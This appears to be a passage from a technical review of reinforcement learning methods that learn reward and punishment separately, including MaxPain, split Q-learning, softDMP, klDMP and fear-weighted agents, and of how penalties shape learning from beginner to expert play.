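A worst-case value measures how soon the agent could reach a danger, regardless of how likely it is to do so. An agent in A would have to make three wrong moves in a row to fall, yet every move in A has a pain value of at least 0.86. In a game where the agent can reach some hazard from anywhere, nearly every state has a high pain value, and only the small differences between moves can guide the agent.

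The estimates in dead-end discovery match the first column, apart from discounting. They mark only the step into the pit, while MaxPain also marks moves that bring the agent closer to it. β-pessimistic Q-learning with β at 1 applies the worst case to the combined value of reward and punishment, so its estimate also leaves out rewards that the worst action would miss. MaxPain avoids this by using the best case for rewards.

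### Split Q-learning

Another method splits rewards but keeps the best case for both halves. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2019), in *Split Q Learning*, wanted a learner that could imitate the way people with various neurological and psychiatric conditions respond to reward and loss. In the version that Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020) give in *A Story of Two Streams*, the update for gains is

$$Q^{+}(s,a) \leftarrow \lambda_{+} Q^{+}(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,w_{+} r^{+} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{+}(s',a') - Q^{+}(s,a)\big]$$

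The update for losses has the same form but uses its own weights, λ₋ and w₋, and treats losses as negative numbers. The w weights set how strongly a new gain or loss counts, and the λ weights set how much of the old estimate is kept in each update. When all four weights are 1, the agent runs two ordinary Q-learners in parallel and picks the action with the highest sum of their two values.

Taking the maximum over losses assumes that the agent will avoid them from the next step on, as in the first column of the table. The sum can also be too optimistic, because the maximum for each half can come from a different future action. If one action brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 1, and the other brings nothing, the two halves give the state a value of 1 + 0 = 1, although neither action is worth more than 0. MaxPain makes the opposite error. If one action brings a gain of 1 and the other a loss of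 1, it records both, even though an agent could take the gain and avoid the loss.

Lin and colleagues instead say the difference is that MaxPain selects the future actions for both halves from one combined value, so the version they tested may not behave like the one Wang and Uchibe describe.

The tests of split Q-learning are small and now mainly of historical interest. In *A Story of Two Streams*, agents chose between two gambles, with 100 randomly generated sets of payoffs. MaxPain beat split Q-learning by 74 to 26 and standard Q-learning by 53 to 47, while standard Q-learning beat split Q-learning by 63 to 37. These results hardly fit the abstract's claim that split agents consistently outperformed standard ones on tasks with particular reward distributions. An agent that learned only from gains lost to standard Q-learning by 65 to 35, and one that learned only from losses did worse,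 losing by 90 to 10.

A follow-up, *Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2020), added a simpler one-step gamble. Standard Q-learning beat split Q-learning by 43 to 37 and MaxPain by 42 to 38, but these margins are too small to show which algorithm is better.

The results in Pac-Man look better for split Q-learning. Agents earned 10 points for eating a dot, 200 for eating a frightened ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. They lost 1 point per step and 500 for touching an ordinary ghost, which also ended the game. Agents played 1,000 games under fixed rewards and under three schemes that changed the rewards every ten games, by switching off the gains or losses, multiplying them by 100, or reversing their signs. Lin and colleagues report that split Q-learning outscored standard Q-learning in all four settings and that MaxPain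 did poorly, but they show the scores only as a graph. The follow-up used 200 games and describes the split agents' performance only as "competitive". The 2019 paper covered nine different games, including Pac-Man, Pong and Snake, and reported preliminary gains over standard Q-learning in certain conditions.

One Pac-Man agent shows what an extreme imbalance can do. It had the settings that Lin and colleagues call "chronic pain", with both weights at 0.5 for gains and 1 for losses. A λ of 0.5 repeatedly halves the stored value, and new experience replaces less of it as the learning rate falls. In a table-based learner with their learning rate, only about 2% of an immediate gain remains in the estimate after 100 visits, while losses count in full. The agent hid in a corner far from the ghosts, ignored the dots next to it, and let the cost of each step drag its score far below zero. (Lin and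 colleagues caution that these settings do not claim to model the disorders accurately.)

### Between the best case and the worst

Wang and Uchibe replaced MaxPain's hard maximum and minimum with an adjustable average in a method called softDMP. For a state with |A| actions, the average is

$$M_\kappa(s) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\Big[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}\Big]$$

A large positive κ gives the value of the best action, a κ near 0 gives the plain average, and a large negative κ gives the value of the worst action. With two actions worth 0 and −1, the result is −0.14 when κ is 5, −0.5 when κ is close to 0, and −0.86 when κ is −5.

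They compared these settings in a gridworld and a chain of states that contained only punishments. Negative values spread poorly when κ was zero or positive, but spread across the states when κ was negative. In the chain, the softer averages also passed back punishments of different sizes, whereas a strict minimum follows only the worst future path.

A pain-avoiding agent creates a second problem for its own pain estimate. The estimate describes what would happen if the agent sought pain, but the agent avoids pain, so its replay buffer fills with safe and rewarding moves. softDMP therefore keeps two buffers. It compares how likely each recorded move was under a pain-seeking policy and under the gain-seeking one:

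$$D = \frac{\pi^{\text{pain}}(a \mid s)}{\pi^{\text{pain}}(a \mid s) + \pi^{+}(a \mid s)}$$

If the pain-seeking policy would make a move 60% of the time and the gain-seeking policy 20% of the time, D is 0.75. Moves with a high D go to the buffer for the pain value and the rest go to the buffer for gains. In simulated maze navigation, two buffers worked better than one, but they cannot supply painful experiences that the agent never had.

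### Two policies that shape each other

SoftDMP learns about reward and pain independently and combines them only when the agent chooses a move. This wastes moves in safe places. If all four possible moves carry the same pain value, the pain-avoiding policy chooses among them at random. An agent that weights the two policies equally (w = 0.5) then makes the best move only 62.5% of the time, even if it knows which move is best.

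Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, address this with klDMP, in which each policy serves as a prior for the other. A prior is the set of probabilities that a policy starts from before its own values adjust them:

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) \propto \pi^{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\kappa Q^{+}(s,a)}$$

$$\pi^{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi^{+}(a \mid s)\,e^{-\kappa P(s,a)}$$

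When every move is equally painful, the pain-avoiding policy now copies the gain-seeking policy instead of moving at random. The gain-seeking policy starts with a low probability of making dangerous moves.

Suppose the pain-avoiding policy takes the short route 20% of the time at the fork of the two-route game. With κ at 5 and values of 0.772 for the short route and 0.569 for the long one, the gain-seeking policy takes the short route 41% of the time, compared with 73% if it had started from equal probabilities. With κ at 20, it takes the short route 94% of the time, because a larger κ gives the values more influence relative to the pain-avoiding policy.

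The priors also affect the value updates. Each learner estimates the value of the next state with an average like softDMP's, but weights the actions by the other policy's probabilities instead of equally. A reward therefore adds less to the value of earlier states if the agent can reach it only through actions to which the pain-avoiding policy gives low probability.

Early in training, this coupling can make the learner strongly favor a move because of noise. Each time the learner applies both formulas, it multiplies the odds of choosing one move over another by e raised to κ times the difference between their values of Q⁺ − P. In an untrained agent, a difference of 0.01 may be pure noise, but if κ is 100, it multiplies the odds by 2.7 per round, so even odds exceed 1,000 to 1 after seven rounds.

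Once a move has almost no prior probability, it also nearly vanishes from the value updates. Take a state with two moves, one harmless and one with a pain of 0.1. If the prior gives the painful move a probability of 0.001, the state's pain value is 0.031 instead of nearly 0.1, and earlier states receive a much weaker warning. Wang and Uchibe therefore soften each prior by mixing in equal probabilities:

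$$\pi^{\text{soft}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

When ε is 0.3, the painful move's prior probability rises to 0.15 and the state's pain value rises to 0.081. When ε is 1, the priors are uniform and the method averages in the same way as softDMP.

The gridworld experiments gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for hitting an obstacle. Without softening, the gain-seeking policy became too deterministic too soon, punishment values hardly spread, and the agent took shortcuts close to the obstacles. Averaged over five runs, an ε between 0.3 and 0.6 gave shorter paths sooner while keeping collisions low. In a larger maze with three rooms, strongly coupled agents with one replay buffer, or with none, often reverted to risky shortcuts. Separate buffers restored the punishment values and left the reward values largely unchanged.

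Wang and Uchibe then compared klDMP with DQN, soft Q-learning and softDMP in three simulated mazes. The agent controlled a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. Reaching the goal earned 5 and each collision cost 0.5. All four methods learned to reach the goal, and the differences lay in how directly they got there and how often they hit something:

- DQN took the longest paths and had the most collisions, particularly in the three-room maze.
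- Soft Q-learning, set to value each state by the plain average of its actions, had far fewer collisions but also took long paths.
- softDMP reduced collisions quickly at the start and found efficient paths, but its collision rate in the three-room maze varied considerably.
- klDMP learned slightly more slowly at first, then matched softDMP's efficiency with steadier collision rates.

Wang and Uchibe plot averages of five runs without printing the values, so the size of each advantage is hard to judge. They also tuned klDMP's κ and ε for this study, while the other methods used the best settings from their 2024 paper. softDMP's rapid early fall in collisions resembles the survive-first pattern. Wang and Uchibe suggest that the punishment half may dominate the agent's choices at first. If so, the order comes from the method's design, and an ordinary agent has no punishment half.

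Separate values can also make an agent less cautious. In *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習* ("Safe reinforcement learning that takes reward and punishment into account"), 青谷 describes a robot object-pushing task. A standard policy-gradient learner emphasized safety so much that it failed to learn the task. A version with separate values for reward and punishment learned it at the same level of safety.

### A fear system that responds to surprise

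The designer usually picks the weight on punishment in these methods, but Mahajan and colleagues let it change with the agent's uncertainty. Their model combines an ordinary Q-learner, which learns from all rewards and punishments, with a fear system that learns only how much pain to expect in each state. They call the fear system Pavlovian because it triggers a fixed type of response, withdrawal, whether or not it helps.

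If V_p(s) is the expected pain, the agent's preference for each action is

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega\,V_p(s)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is a withdrawal}]$$

The last factor is 1 for withdrawal actions and 0 for all others. When ω is 0, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and when ω is 1, only fear distinguishes one action from another.

The weight ω follows a running average, Ω, of the size of the Q-learner's prediction errors:

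$$\Omega \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\Omega + \alpha\,|\delta|, \qquad \omega = \min(m\,\Omega,\; 1)$$

In the main gridworld, α was 0.06 and m was 6.5. Large prediction errors mean the agent does not yet understand its surroundings, so it becomes more cautious. As its predictions improve, the errors shrink and the Q-learner takes over.

The rule does not distinguish between good and bad surprises. If Ω starts at 0, an agent that meets its first painful state, worth −0.1, raises ω to 0.04. An agent that instead reaches the goal for the first time, worth 1, raises it to 0.39. Reaching the goal can therefore make the agent much more wary of pain than meeting a painful state does.

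Caution also doesn't fade completely in a game with unavoidable chance. An agent that has mastered the short route in the two-route game still makes prediction errors averaging 0.18 in size on the last step. Spread over four steps, that is 0.045 per step, which gives an ω of about 0.29. On the long route, where nothing is uncertain, ω falls to 0.

### The fear system in gridworlds

In the main test, agents crossed a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1 while avoiding states with a penalty of 0.1. They slipped sideways on one move in ten. Mahajan and colleagues measured total pain and total steps over 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs.

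When ω was fixed, raising it as far as 0.5 gave fear more influence, which reduced pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because it lost track of the goal and each episode continued until it reached the goal. An agent with a flexible ω suffered almost as little pain as the one fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 because the slips kept causing errors.

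Two features of the set-up favour the flexible agent. First, Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best settings of the running average and its multiplier in each gridworld, and they claim only that some settings ease the trade-off. Second, the agent had already learned which actions counted as withdrawal by practising in the same grid with only punishments, before the 1,000 counted episodes began. Mahajan and colleagues treat this practice as a stand-in for evolution, but a game agent would need extra play to get it.

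A second test shows the effect of the "un-erasable" memory. In a T-shaped maze, a reward of 0.1 lay to the left and a reward of 1 lay to the right, behind a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5 for crossing. After discounting, the right side was only slightly better, and an ordinary Q-learner went to each side about equally often. Agents with a higher fixed ω chose the small reward more often. They crossed the patch less, so less of the large reward's value spread back to the states leading to it.

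In a third grid, with three routes of varying pain, fixed fear reduced pain for ω up to 0.7. Above 0.7, agents could suffer more pain and take more steps. They tried to stay in pain-free states while still searching for the goal, and the longer they wandered, the more often they ended up in painful states.

### People and electric shocks

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for a flexible fear response in people. Twenty-eight volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and saw a jellyfish on each of 240 trials. When it changed colour, they had to either touch it or pull their hand back, and the wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock.

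The task used four colours, each on 60 trials. For two of them, the correct response avoided the shock 80% of the time throughout. For the other two, the chance of a shock was 50% in the first half whatever the person did, and the correct response avoided it 80% of the time only in the second half. Someone who always chose correctly would receive 66 shocks on average, and someone who guessed would receive 120. The volunteers received an average of 88.96 (SD 12.62), so they had learned much of the task.

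The simplest tests for a fear bias, which looked directly at choices and reaction times, found no statistically significant effect. Mahajan and colleagues explain that these measures cannot distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one, so they compared mathematical models of the volunteers' behaviour. A model with a flexible ω fitted better than one with a fixed ω, both for choices alone and for choices and reaction times together. In the best model, ω fell during the experiment.

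The largest improvement in fit came from adding a simple, constant preference for one response, which for most people was touching the jellyfish. Changing ω from fixed to flexible gave the next largest. Control only increased during the experiment, so a fear response that faded with practice could look the same as one that depended on uncertainty. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would include colours that became less predictable. Because none of their models allowed for differences in punishment sensitivity, the experiment also could not test the simpler explanation they had conceded was possible.

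### When a separate punishment value helps

Whether the cautious agent in the T-maze made a mistake depends on what the pain value represents. If a pain of 0.5 really offsets half of the large reward, the agent gave up a better outcome for no reason. If the pain represents damage that could end the agent's life, and the designer had no good way to weigh that against reward, turning back was sensible. Mahajan and colleagues describe their fear bias as a wrong solution to the correct problem, and CVaR as a correct solution to a different problem. Learning about reward and punishment separately therefore suits harms that the designer cannot weigh against reward. If the reward function already weighs them correctly, separation can only distort the agent's choice.

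A separate value for punishment is also useful when rewards change but dangers stay the same. MaxPain's worst-case estimate depends on the punishments and the layout of the game, so a designer can move the goal or change its value without making the agent relearn where the pits are. An ordinary Q-value combines rewards and punishments, so a new goal makes the whole value out of date.

The same persistence does harm when a danger disappears. An agent that stays away never finds out that the place is now safe, so its pain estimate doesn't change. A flexible ω helps only if the agent keeps gathering experience that reduces its errors. Mahajan and colleagues see a parallel in chronic pain, where people who avoid moving may never discover that movement no longer hurts. They suggest that treatment should aim to make the weighting more flexible, for example by helping patients tell what they can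 control from what they cannot, instead of simply training them to be less afraid.

None of the main comparisons shows that an agent needs two values to get these benefits. In the TurtleBot mazes, DQN trained with the same collision penalty of 0.5 as the agents it was compared with, and the Q-learner in the fear experiments received the same pain of 0.1 as the fearful agents. A fairer test would train the single-value learner with a range of penalties and compare its best result with that of the two-value agent. Subtracting costs from the reward worked well in Doom's Precipice Plunge, so a well-chosen penalty might close much of the gap here too.

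## How learning changes from poor to expert play

A single loss barely changes a policy-gradient agent that loses almost every game, but it greatly changes one that almost always wins. This difference follows from the update rule and affects how useful penalties are at each stage of training.

### The weight of a win and of a loss

Suppose an episode returns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, without discounting. If the agent's success rate is p, its average return is also p, and so is an accurate baseline. The update weights each action in the episode by the return minus the baseline, which is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss.

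| Success rate | Weight of one win | Weight of one loss | All wins in 10,000 episodes | All losses in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | −0.01 | 99 | −99 |
| 10% | 0.90 | −0.10 | 900 | −900 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 2,500 | −2,500 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.90 | 900 | −900 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.99 | 99 | −99 |

At a success rate of 1%, one win weighs 99 times as much as one loss, and the ratio reverses at 99%. Q-learning shows the same pattern, since an agent that has mastered the short route in the two-route game learns much more from a fall than from reaching the goal.

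The last two columns show that wins and losses have equal total weight at every skill level, because the rarer outcome counts for more each time. The total is largest at a 50% win rate and small at both ends. Beginners and experts learn little from most episodes because beginners expect to lose and experts expect to win.

### Rewarding only wins or punishing only losses

Without a baseline, the designer's choice of rewards determines which episodes change the policy. If a win returns 1 and a loss returns 0, only wins change it, so an agent that wins 1% of its games learns nothing from the other 99%. If a win returns 0 and a loss returns −1, the same agent updates its policy after almost every game, while an expert that loses 1% of its games updates only after those losses.

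Yet the average update is the same under both schemes. Let g_win be the average gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions in episodes it wins, and g_loss the average in episodes it loses. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, these gradients cancel over all episodes:

$$p\,g_{\text{win}} + (1-p)\,g_{\text{loss}} = 0$$

Rewarding wins gives an average update of p g_win, where p is the success rate and g_win is the average gradient in a win. Punishing losses gives −(1 − p) g_loss, where g_loss is the average gradient in a loss. These two updates are equal, so a beginner learns very little from one loss. At a success rate of 1%, the average gradient in a loss is 1/99 as large as in a win.

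The schemes differ in how much individual updates vary around that average. If gradients are about the same size in wins and losses, the mean squared size of an update is proportional to the following values.

| Success rate | Reward wins only | Punish losses only | Use p as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

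For a beginner, punishing losses produces the same average improvement as rewarding wins but with about 99 times as much noise, while for an expert, rewarding wins is noisier. A baseline does at least as well as either scheme at every level because it gives more weight to the rarer outcome.

This comparison leaves out the time before the first win, when an agent that learns only from wins does not change at all. A punished agent starts changing immediately, even if most of the changes are noise. The comparison also treats the result of the whole episode as one signal, but a penalty right after a mistake gives the learner much more information about which action to avoid.

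### The RL Perceptron

In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) analyse a model simple enough that they can solve for the whole course of learning. A student network receives a long list of random numbers at each step and chooses left or right according to the sign of their weighted sum. A teacher network of the same form, with fixed weights, determines which choice is correct. After T choices, the student learns only whether the episode succeeded, which in the basic version requires all T choices to be correct.

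Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal when every choice must be right, as the table shows for T = 13. The overlap ρ measures how closely the student's weights align with the teacher's, with 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

| Accuracy per choice | Overlap ρ | Chance of surviving 13 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.00012 |
| 95% | 0.988 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.9995 | 0.88 |

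A student that guesses survives about one in 8,192 episodes, and one that chooses correctly 95% of the time still fails in almost half of its episodes.

In the limit of very many inputs, Patel and colleagues derive an exact equation for the average change in the overlap. Rearranging it to separate progress from noise gives

$$\frac{d\rho}{d\alpha} = \frac{(\eta_1+\eta_2)(1-\rho^2)P^{T-1}}{\sqrt{2\pi Q}} - \frac{\rho}{2TQ}\Big[\eta_1^2P^T + \eta_2^2(1-P^T)\Big]$$

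Here α is the number of episodes divided by the number of inputs, and P is the accuracy per choice, equal to 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. Q is the squared length of the student's weight vector, divided by the number of inputs. The learning rate multiplied by the reward for success is η₁, and the learning rate multiplied by the penalty for failure is η₂.

The penalty helps by increasing the gap between success and failure, η₁ + η₂, which drives progress in the first term. But it also adds η₂²(1 − P^T) to the second term, which represents random updates that turn the student away from the teacher. The same noise appears in the comparison of rewarded wins and punished losses. For a beginner, 1 − P^T is almost 1, so nearly every episode adds noise from the penalty.

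### What a penalty does at each stage

With no penalty, the student's average reward stays close to 0 for a long time and then rises quickly. The first term explains this plateau. A choice contributes to progress only if the other T − 1 choices were also correct. For T = 13, the probability of this is 1/4,096 when the student is guessing and 0.28 when it is 90% accurate. Patel and colleagues found that longer episodes produce longer plateaus. These plateaus do not occur when a perceptron is given the correct answer to every example.

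Adding a penalty shortens the plateau because the student also updates its weights after failures. But the benefit can disappear after a slight improvement in accuracy. The table gives the rate of progress from the equation, in units of 0.0001, for T = 13, a reward η₁ of 1 and a weight vector of fixed length (Q = 1).

| Penalty η₂ | Progress at 50% accuracy | Progress at 54.8% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
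| 0 | 0.97 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 2.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| 0.24 | 1.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | −1.50 |

With a penalty of 0.3, the student learns faster at first than with any smaller penalty in the table but never reaches 54.8% accuracy. On average, its progress stops at an overlap of about 0.055, where it chooses correctly about 52% of the time. Patel and colleagues call such a stopping point a fixed point.

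A much better fixed point exists under the same penalty, at an overlap of about 0.96. To reach it, the student would have to start with an overlap above about 0.33, or 61% accuracy. Patel and colleagues call this regime "hybrid-hard" because a good solution exists, but a student with random initial weights will very probably settle on the bad one. For the settings in the table, the regime extends from a penalty of about 0.25 to a little over 0.7. Above that, only the bad fixed point remains, and when the penalty equals the reward, the student does barely better than guessing.

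Shorter episodes shrink the hybrid-hard regime, and sufficiently short ones remove it. Some penalties can still be harmful then, because the one remaining fixed point may be poor. In simulations with a finite number of inputs, a student sometimes got past the bad fixed point by chance, so results varied widely between runs.

The student can also end up with a poor policy when the length of its weight vector can change. With eight choices and a reward of 1, a student with no penalty eventually matches the teacher perfectly. With a penalty of 0.045, the result depends on the initial overlap, and with a penalty of 0.05, the student never matches the teacher perfectly.

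Even a penalty too small to trap the student can slow its learning. Patel and colleagues measured the time needed to get within 1% of the final overlap, for episodes of 13 and 20 choices. Very small penalties shortened this time slightly, but larger ones lengthened it, and it rose sharply as the penalty approached the value at which the bad fixed point appears. This happens because the student starts faster but then almost stops near 55% accuracy before improving further, as the row for 0.24 shows.

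According to the equation, a penalty generally becomes more useful as the student wins more often. The penalty that gives the fastest progress is about 0.025 at 55% accuracy and 0.20 at 86%. The very start is an exception, because noise cannot set back a student with no overlap. A designer could therefore train without a penalty until the student is no longer at risk of getting stuck, then add one. Patel and colleagues calculated schedules for the learning rate and the episode length, but not for the penalty. With a weight vector of fixed length, the best learning rate falls during training and the best episode length rises. If the learning rate is 1, their formula gives an episode length of about 3 choices at 75% accuracy and about 20 at 91%.

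### Faster learning with looser rewards

Rewarding episodes that contain some mistakes also shortens the plateau. If 10 correct choices out of 13 are enough, a guessing student succeeds in 4.6% of episodes, compared with 0.012% when all 13 must be correct. Patel and colleagues found that looser conditions sped up early learning but reduced final accuracy. Rewarding an episode with three wrong choices makes the student more likely to repeat those mistakes.

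The stricter condition wastes most early episodes, but it eventually produces a student that agrees more closely with the teacher. Patel and colleagues call this a speed-accuracy trade-off. They got the same qualitative results when they repeated the main simulations with an exact policy-gradient update and a slightly random policy.

The model's exact results depend on a drastic simplification in which every observation is an independent random draw, unaffected by the student's actions. The student cannot walk towards a pit, move away from one or enter a dead end, and it can score only by surviving. The model shows how rewards and penalties change learning as accuracy rises, but not how an agent divides its effort between avoiding harm and reaching a goal.

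### Survival in Bossfight and Pong

Patel and colleagues tested the trade-off in two games where actions do have later consequences. The first was a modified version of the Procgen game Bossfight, in which a large enemy fires projectiles at the agent. The agent could only move left or right and won by surviving for 100 steps. Asteroids at both edges destroyed the agent on contact, so it could not hide in a corner. The policy network was close to the perceptron in the theory, with a single layer connecting 6,720 pixel values to the probability of each move.

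Patel and colleagues trained some agents with one life and others with four. Having four lives loosens the reward condition, because the agent can take three hits and still win. They then tested every agent with one life and averaged the results over ten training runs. The agents trained with four lives improved faster at first, but those trained with one eventually overtook them.

A single-layer policy has one weight for each pixel and colour, so its weights show how an object in any position affects the agent's moves. In both groups, the weights for the top third of the screen moved the agent beneath the enemy, so that projectiles came straight down and were easier to dodge. The weights for the middle third made it dodge, and those for the bottom third kept it away from asteroids. The agents trained with one life had stronger weights for dodging. Because these weights were taken at the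 end of training, they cannot show whether the agent learned to dodge before it learned to position itself.

The positioning result also shows how easily a move towards something can be mistaken for pursuit. In this experiment, moving under the enemy makes projectiles easier to avoid. Patel and colleagues had removed the option of defeating the enemy, so the agent could not score by attacking. The experiment therefore measures how well different agents learned to avoid harm, but does not compare avoidance with pursuit.

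Patel and colleagues ran their second test on the Atari game Pong, using a deeper network. The agent received a reward only if it kept returning the ball until a time limit, and a miss ended the episode. They used limits of 30, 50, 70 and 90 steps and trained 20 agents for each comparison.

Agents with shorter limits learned faster. Those with limits of 50 or 70 steps later survived significantly longer than those with a limit of 30 (p = 0.00096 and p = 0.00002, respectively). The advantage of 70 steps over 50 was less certain (p = 0.079), and agents with a limit of 90 never overtook the others. Patel and colleagues expect that the 90-step agents would have overtaken them with more training, since these agents were not yet winning consistently when the experiment stopped. The Pong results support the claim that strict conditions slow early learning, but only partly support the claim that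 they eventually lead to better play.

Neither experiment included a penalty for failure, so neither tests the model's predictions about traps and slowing. The researchers also centred and rescaled the returns before each update. This may have given losses a negative weight, much as a baseline does.

### Learning rates for rare and common rewards

Risk-sensitive learning, which uses separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, also changes the balance between wins and losses. In the conference abstract *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, Cazé and van der Meer (2010) compared three agents on choices between two options with different chances of reward. One agent learned more from good surprises, one more from bad ones, and one equally from both. The first did best when the chances of reward were 10% and 20%, and the second did best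 when they were 80% and 90%.

This happens because unequal learning rates can exaggerate the difference between two similar options. As on the short route, the value of an option with success rate p settles at pη⁺/(pη⁺ + (1 − p)η⁻). This formula gives the following gap between the two settled values:

| Success rates | Equal rates | Good surprises count six times as much | Bad surprises count six times as much |
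|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 80% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A ratio of six to one gives the widest gap in each case. A wide gap helps an agent whose choices are partly random, because random fluctuations in its estimates are less likely to make the worse option look better. Cazé and van der Meer found that the result held for two common ways of adding randomness to choices.

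This seems at first to describe an improving agent well. When the agent's options succeed 1% and 2% of the time, the best learning rate for good surprises is about 70 times the rate for bad ones. When they succeed 98% and 99% of the time, the ratio is reversed. The agent should therefore learn more from losses and less from wins as it improves, as a policy-gradient agent with an accurate baseline does automatically.

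But the settings have to change at the right time. In the table, a ratio suited to a beginner leaves a more skilled agent with a gap of 0.02, a fifth of what equal rates would give. The formula also applies only once the values have settled, and *Three heads are better than two* (Harada, 2021) points out that real performance includes the period before that. An agent whose success rate keeps rising may spend most of its training in this period.

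In simulations from *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, agents earned more reward with a low learning rate for bad surprises when the chances of reward stayed the same. High learning rates, particularly for bad surprises, helped when the chances changed, probably because bad surprises come in a burst after a good option becomes worse. An improving agent's options mostly get better, so the same reasoning would favour learning quickly from good surprises, even if the agent already wins often.

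Unequal learning rates can also change which risks an agent takes. In the two-route game, the short route succeeds 90% of the time. An agent best distinguishes success rates near 90% when it learns about nine times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones, but it switches to the long route when that ratio reaches 4.6. A ratio that helped it compare two similar short routes would therefore make it reject both for a safe route with a lower average return.

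In *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Homma and Takezawa (2024) simulated agents that chose between a safer option and a riskier one, and let the agents' learning rates for good and bad surprises evolve over 5,000 generations. The best balance between the two rates depended on which option had the higher average reward. In the 35 tasks where the safer option was better, the rate for bad surprises evolved to be higher. In the 35 tasks where the riskier option was better, the rate for good surprises evolved to be higher in all but three.

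When Homma and Takezawa gave agents four tasks in a lifetime, the average learning rate was higher for good surprises than for bad ones, as long as the risky option was the better choice in at least one task. Agents that react strongly to bad luck can abandon a risky option and never gather the experience that would correct their estimate of it. Each agent kept the same learning rates for life, so the results do not show how the rates should change with skill.

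Animals may adjust their learning as they improve. *Regulation of reinforcement learning parameters captures long-term changes in rat behaviour* followed 24 rats for 24 days as they learned which of three levers gave a reward. The changes in their behaviour were captured by a model in which the average reward controlled either the learning rate or the randomness of choices. A game agent could use its recent success rate in a similar way, but the rat study did not test separate adjustments for good and bad surprises.

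### Does survival come first?

The best argument for the intuition that agents learn to survive before they learn to score is that beginners meet harm early and often. An agent that wins 1% of its games will lose about 990 of its first 1,000. If stepping into a pit brings an immediate penalty, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 will have learned 65% of that penalty after ten falls, quite possibly before its first win. Surviving also gives the agent more time to find rewards.

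However, frequent losses may not teach an agent much. If a game has 13 binary choices and only one winning sequence, a loss rules out just one of 8,192 sequences, while a win identifies the right one. If dying carries no penalty, as in the two-route game, a Q-learner that has never scored learns nothing from a death. Some games, such as the running task HalfCheetah, have no failure state.

A small model shows how both arguments can be right in different games. Suppose the agent first has to survive a hazard, which it does with probability s, and then has to score, which it does with probability g. Scoring gives a reward of 1, and dying incurs a penalty of c. The expected return is

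$$J = s\,g - c\,(1-s)$$

If each skill has its own parameter, a for survival and b for scoring, and each acts through the usual S-shaped logistic function, then the policy gradient for each is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = (g+c)\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = s\,g(1-g)$$

| Situation | s | g | c | Gradient for survival | Gradient for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring is the harder skill, no penalty | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
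| Same skills, with a penalty | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2525 | 0.0050 |
| Survival is the harder skill, no penalty | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| Survival nearly mastered, with a penalty | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0149 | 0.2475 |

Without a penalty, the weaker skill has the larger gradient. With a penalty, an agent that cannot yet score has a strong incentive to get better at surviving, and its learning shifts to scoring once it rarely dies. The second and fourth rows together show the order the intuition predicts. The first row shows the opposite order in the same game because the designer removed the penalty.

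The model leaves out noise, which can be severe when an agent learns from frequent penalties. It also assumes that practising one skill leaves the other unchanged, whereas a neural network uses many of the same parameters for both. But in the model, the order in which the skills are learned depends on the rewards and on which skill is harder, so no single order should hold for all games.

The order also varied in the Doom experiments. Agents improved at scoring first in Remedy Rush, but at survival first in the severe version of Precipice Plunge. Agents with a separate system for punishment may reduce harm first simply because of their design.

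A direct test would train ordinary agents in unmodified games and record deaths and scoring separately throughout training. Suitable environments would include Atari, Procgen, Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools, and NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run. Patel and colleagues' modified versions of Bossfight and Pong do not provide this test, because agents could earn reward only by surviving.

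The ordinary score would not be enough either, because it rises with survival. Suppose an agent collects one point every ten steps and lives for 100 steps, scoring 10. If it learns to live for 200 steps without getting better at collecting points, its score doubles. Researchers would need to compare deaths per 1,000 steps with points per 1,000 steps, and repeat the training with different penalties. Testing saved copies of the agent in levels without hazards or without rewards would further help separate its skill at avoiding hazards from its skill at collecting points.

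### Two agents that must avoid each other

When two agents learn in the same game, each can be both a competitor and a hazard to the other. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two deep Q-learning agents on a 64-by-64 grid in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*. Each agent started at one edge and had to reach the opposite edge. It received a reward for arriving, a small penalty for every step before that, and a large penalty for colliding with the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side.

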